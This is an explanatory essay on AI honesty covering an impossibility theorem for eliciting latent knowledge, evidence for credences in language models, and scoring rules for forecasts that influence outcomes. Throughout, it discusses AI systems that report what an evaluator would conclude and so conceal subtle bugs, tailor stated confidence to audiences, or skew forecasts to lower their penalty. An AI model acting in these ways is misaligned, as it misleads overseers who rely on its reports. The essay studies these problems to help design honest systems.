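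*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem with *causal influence diagrams*. These are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects, with separate symbols for facts about the world, the agent's decision and its reward. An arrow from a fact to the decision means the agent observes the fact before it answers.

Their main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives a question along with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and its developers reward it for correct answers. They can check answers about temperature against the measurements, but they have no record of whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI may be able to guess it. But the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, because the developers can't base a reward on something they don't observe.

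An answer is *honest*, by their definition, if no other answer is more probable given the agent's world model and observations. If the agent gives sun a probability of 0.6, and rain and fog 0.2 each, its honest answer is "sun". The answer would be the same if it gave sun 0.99, so an honest answer in this sense reveals much less than a reported credence would.

An agent is *robustly capable* if it earns the highest possible expected reward however the environment changes. Suppose the developers check the weather reporter's answers against a second station, and the reporter learns that the wind gauge it relies on has jammed at zero. If it is robustly capable, it stops answering "no wind" and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

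Rewarding true answers looks like a good way to get honest ones, except on questions that the developers can't mark correctly. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the environment, a capable enough agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones when its observations settle the question.

Suppose an agent learns to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers without making any mistakes during training. An honest agent, which says whether the code is correct, will get full marks, but so will an *evaluation simulator*, which says what the engineer would conclude. Their answers differ only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to find, in which case the simulator says that the code is correct.

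The impossibility theorem generalizes this example. It assumes that the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, and that the training method does not distinguish between agents that behave optimally in training. Being right and agreeing with the evaluator then earn the same reward in every training situation, so the simulator is one of the optimal agents and the method may produce it. No method based only on behavior can therefore guarantee an honest agent, even with perfect feedback.

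If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, an agent scores higher by copying those mistakes than by being right, so every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator.

### How this bears on scoring rules

Friedl and colleagues see two differences between their problem and the one that scoring rules solve. They want training to shape the agent's goal, so that the agent is honest even when it isn't rewarded, whereas a scoring rule takes the goal as given and rewards each report. Their agent also asserts a single value, as language models usually do in conversation, rather than reporting the whole probability distribution that scoring rules require.

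Claudio Heinrich proved that no proper scoring rule exists for eliciting the most likely value of a continuous quantity. When there are finitely many possible answers, paying 1 for the right one is enough, as with the forecaster who had to name the most likely of sun, rain and snow.

Asking for probabilities doesn't avoid the theorem's problem. Suppose two agents are each 90% sure that some code has a bug. The engineer finds this kind of bug only 10% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The honest agent reports 0.9, while the simulator reports 0.09, its probability that the engineer will find a bug. On training examples where the engineer catches every bug, the two agents give the same reports, so they get the same score under every scoring rule.

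The theorem shows that training *may* produce a simulator, but not how likely this dishonesty is. Real training methods favor some solutions over others. If an agent learns to report its own conclusion more easily than to predict the engineer's, most training runs might produce honest agents.

In a small experiment, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*) trained a model to say whether a user's one-digit sums were right. The reward partly favored agreeing with the user, and each prompt included a label showing how much. They then tested the model with a new label describing an evaluator who gave no credit for false agreement. The result depended on chance. The nine runs differed only in their random seed, and the model followed the label in six of them but kept agreeing with wrong sums in the other three. The experiment doesn't directly test the theorem, because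 the feedback was deliberately flawed and agreeing with every wrong sum didn't earn the most reward even in training.

The theorem also leaves open whether methods that use a model's internals can work. An honest agent and a simulator can behave identically in training but compute their answers differently, so a method that inspects the computation might distinguish them. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback. But a simulator may represent both whether the code is correct and what the engineer will say, and someone has to work out which representation is its belief. The post *two challenges for elk* is about this difficulty.

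### Whether language models have credences

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent has beliefs. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that even if models do have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may not work.

Asking many times and counting the answers is less subject to chance than relying on a single stated confidence, but the counts depend on settings the user chooses, such as the *temperature*, which controls how strongly the sampling favors likely words. If a model answers "yes" 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will do so 94% of the time at 0.5 and 67% of the time at 2. Keeling and Street accept that the temperature used in training, typically 1, may be a natural choice, but they see no established mechanism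 that would make the frequency of an answer match the model's confidence in it.

Reading the probabilities directly from the model's output avoids sampling, but these are probabilities of words. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model's probability for the next token is not the strength of a belief, and that someone has to explain how to get from one to the other.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) look for credences in models' behavior. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked three questions about how likely something was and thirteen that required a decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

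They then tested whether a single hidden number for each case could explain all 16 answers. They estimated the number from the probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable difference. For the best models, one stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

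Someone who should act when the probability of an event is above one third should also accept a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept the bet than to act on an equivalent threshold, but this inconsistency had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

Keeling and Street want evidence of internal states that cause behavior, and Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. But the argument for proper scoring requires only a number p such that the agent chooses as if the event had probability p. There does seem to be such a number for the most capable models.

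The experiment can't show that this number is the model's opinion about the world. An evaluation simulator could be just as consistent, because it would base all its probabilities and decisions on its estimate of what the evaluator would conclude.

It is also unclear whether a reported probability reflects a credence of the model or of a single run. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers on a given case came from differences in its reasoning. If a credence belongs to a run, a model can honestly report 0.3 after one argument and 0.4 after another, and the average over all the reasoning it might have written is not the credence of the model or of any run.

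Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Probes do better than chance, so that activity carries information about truth. Keeling and Street reply that a probe would also succeed if it were detecting something like a desire that happened to correlate with the truth. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats its probes' probabilities as estimates of how strongly the model's representations support a statement, not as direct observations of a unique credence.

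### Checking reports against each other

An employer can test a model's reports for consistency without knowing any outcomes, so these tests also work on questions that never resolve. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 in one conversation and not-A a probability of 0.5 in another. If its credence in A is p in both conversations and its credence in not-A is 1 − p, the reports differ from its credences by |0.6 − p| and |p − 0.5|. These errors add up to at least 0.1, so at least one report is off by 0.05 or more.

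*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether models' probabilities for all possible outcomes add up to 1, whether a broader claim gets at least as high a probability as a narrower one, and whether equivalent descriptions get the same probability. Models often failed when the questions came in separate conversations. Stronger models were mostly consistent within a single conversation, where they could see their earlier answers. This is weaker evidence of a stable credence than consistency across separate conversations would be, because a model can make its later answers fit a number it made up earlier.

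*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses a test based on averages. If half of a group of patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 30% chance of heart disease and non-smokers 20%, it should give 25% to a patient described only as a member of the group. According to the paper, a decision maker can truly hold beliefs that fail such tests. A model that fails may therefore be accurately reporting inconsistent beliefs.

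Larger models tend to break the rules of probability less often, according to earlier work that *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites. The probe study found that the probabilities in models' internal representations were rarely exactly consistent, but modest adjustments were generally enough to make them so.

### When the readings disagree

Suppose a model's stated probability is 0.9, its output probabilities imply 0.7, and its decisions fit 0.6. Disagreements like this are common. A review by Steyvers and Peters, cited by Petridis and colleagues, found a persistent gap between the confidence implied by token probabilities and models' stated confidence. The stated confidence was less reliable and more often too high.

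The model's Brier regret for saying 0.9 is then 0, 0.04 or 0.09, depending on which number is its credence. A scoring rule can't show which number that is, because it uses only the report and the outcome. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein that something inside a model should count as a belief only if it meets conditions such as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, it should track the truth, fit with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across subjects and affect what the model does. The use condition would rule out a number that a probe can find but the model never uses.

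If no single reading meets all the conditions, "the model is honest" is too vague to be true or false. We can still make a narrower claim, for example that the stated probability matches the one that best predicts the model's decisions. This comparison is probably the most useful one for an employer who will let the model act on its forecasts.

The pattern of disagreement between a model's reports and its decisions also matters. A model that reports 0.9 whenever its decisions fit 0.6 may just be using the scale differently, and an employer can correct for that. If it reports 0.9 to people who hope for good news and 0.6 to everyone else, while its decisions stay the same, calling it dishonest is much more natural.

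### Forecasts that change the event

Even an agent that has a clear credence and wants the best score may have a reason to misreport if its forecast affects the event. If its credence is p and it reports q, its expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² + p(1 − p). The agent can't change the second term unless its forecast affects the event, but if people act on the forecast, it can reduce that term by choosing a report that makes the event more predictable.

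Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models an event whose probability drifts towards the forecast. Suppose a shop has a 70% chance of selling out of bottled water, and a higher forecast brings in more customers to stock up. After a forecast of q, the probability is

r = 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25q.

If the forecaster reports 0.7, the probability stays at 0.7 and her expected penalty is 0.21. If she reports 0.8, the probability rises to 0.725 and her expected penalty is 0.075² + 0.725 × 0.275 = 0.205. By Chan's formula, 0.8 is her best report. It exaggerates the probability and also makes the shop more likely to sell out. If the forecast had a weight of one half instead of one quarter, her best report would be 1, although the probability of selling out would then be only 0.85.

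In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast honest if it equals the forecaster's credence after she has made it. In the example, only a forecast of 0.7 is honest. They prove that the best-scoring report is almost never honest. For yes/no questions, if the forecast has limited influence on the outcome, some scoring rules bring the best report arbitrarily close to honest, but the stakes then vary enormously between probabilities. With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this.

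Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose to penalize only (q − r)², so that the forecaster gains nothing by making the event more predictable. The employer doesn't know r, but she can estimate the penalty if the same forecast applies to several independent events. If she publishes the forecast for n similar shops and a share s of them sell out, she can charge

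(q − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1),

which equals (q − r)² on average. The forecaster then does best by reporting 0.7. This doesn't work for an event that happens only once.

Forecasts can also influence which action the employer takes. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, one option has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%, and the employer picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. If she says the better option has only a 20% chance, the employer picks the worse one, and her expected penalty falls to about 0.19. Her false forecast is never scored, because nobody tries the better option. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, removes this incentive by having forecasters compete for a fixed total reward. Roughly, choosing a more predictable option raises all their scores together, so none of them gains an advantage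 over the others.

Developers of AI systems can change how training treats the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss methods that fit each new forecast to the outcomes of the previous one and ignore the new forecast's own effect. In the bottled-water example, a forecast of 0.8 leads to a probability of 0.725, which becomes the next forecast. That forecast leads to a probability of about 0.706, and the forecasts converge to 0.7.

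In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose a system that learns only from a fixed set of data, so the effects of its answers never influence its training. They label most of the data as claims that someone made, to discourage the system from repeating what people say. They specify what the labelling should achieve but give no algorithm for it. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agentic systems of this kind.

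When several forecasts would be honest, removing the incentive to manipulate doesn't determine which one the system gives. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an AI that predicts for a newspaper whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they think a run is likely. In this example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the probability of a run once readers had reacted to them. Training that repeatedly fits the forecast to the last outcome ends at 90% if it starts above 60%, and at 10% if it starts below. Both forecasts are honest, but the 90% forecast would probably ruin the bank.
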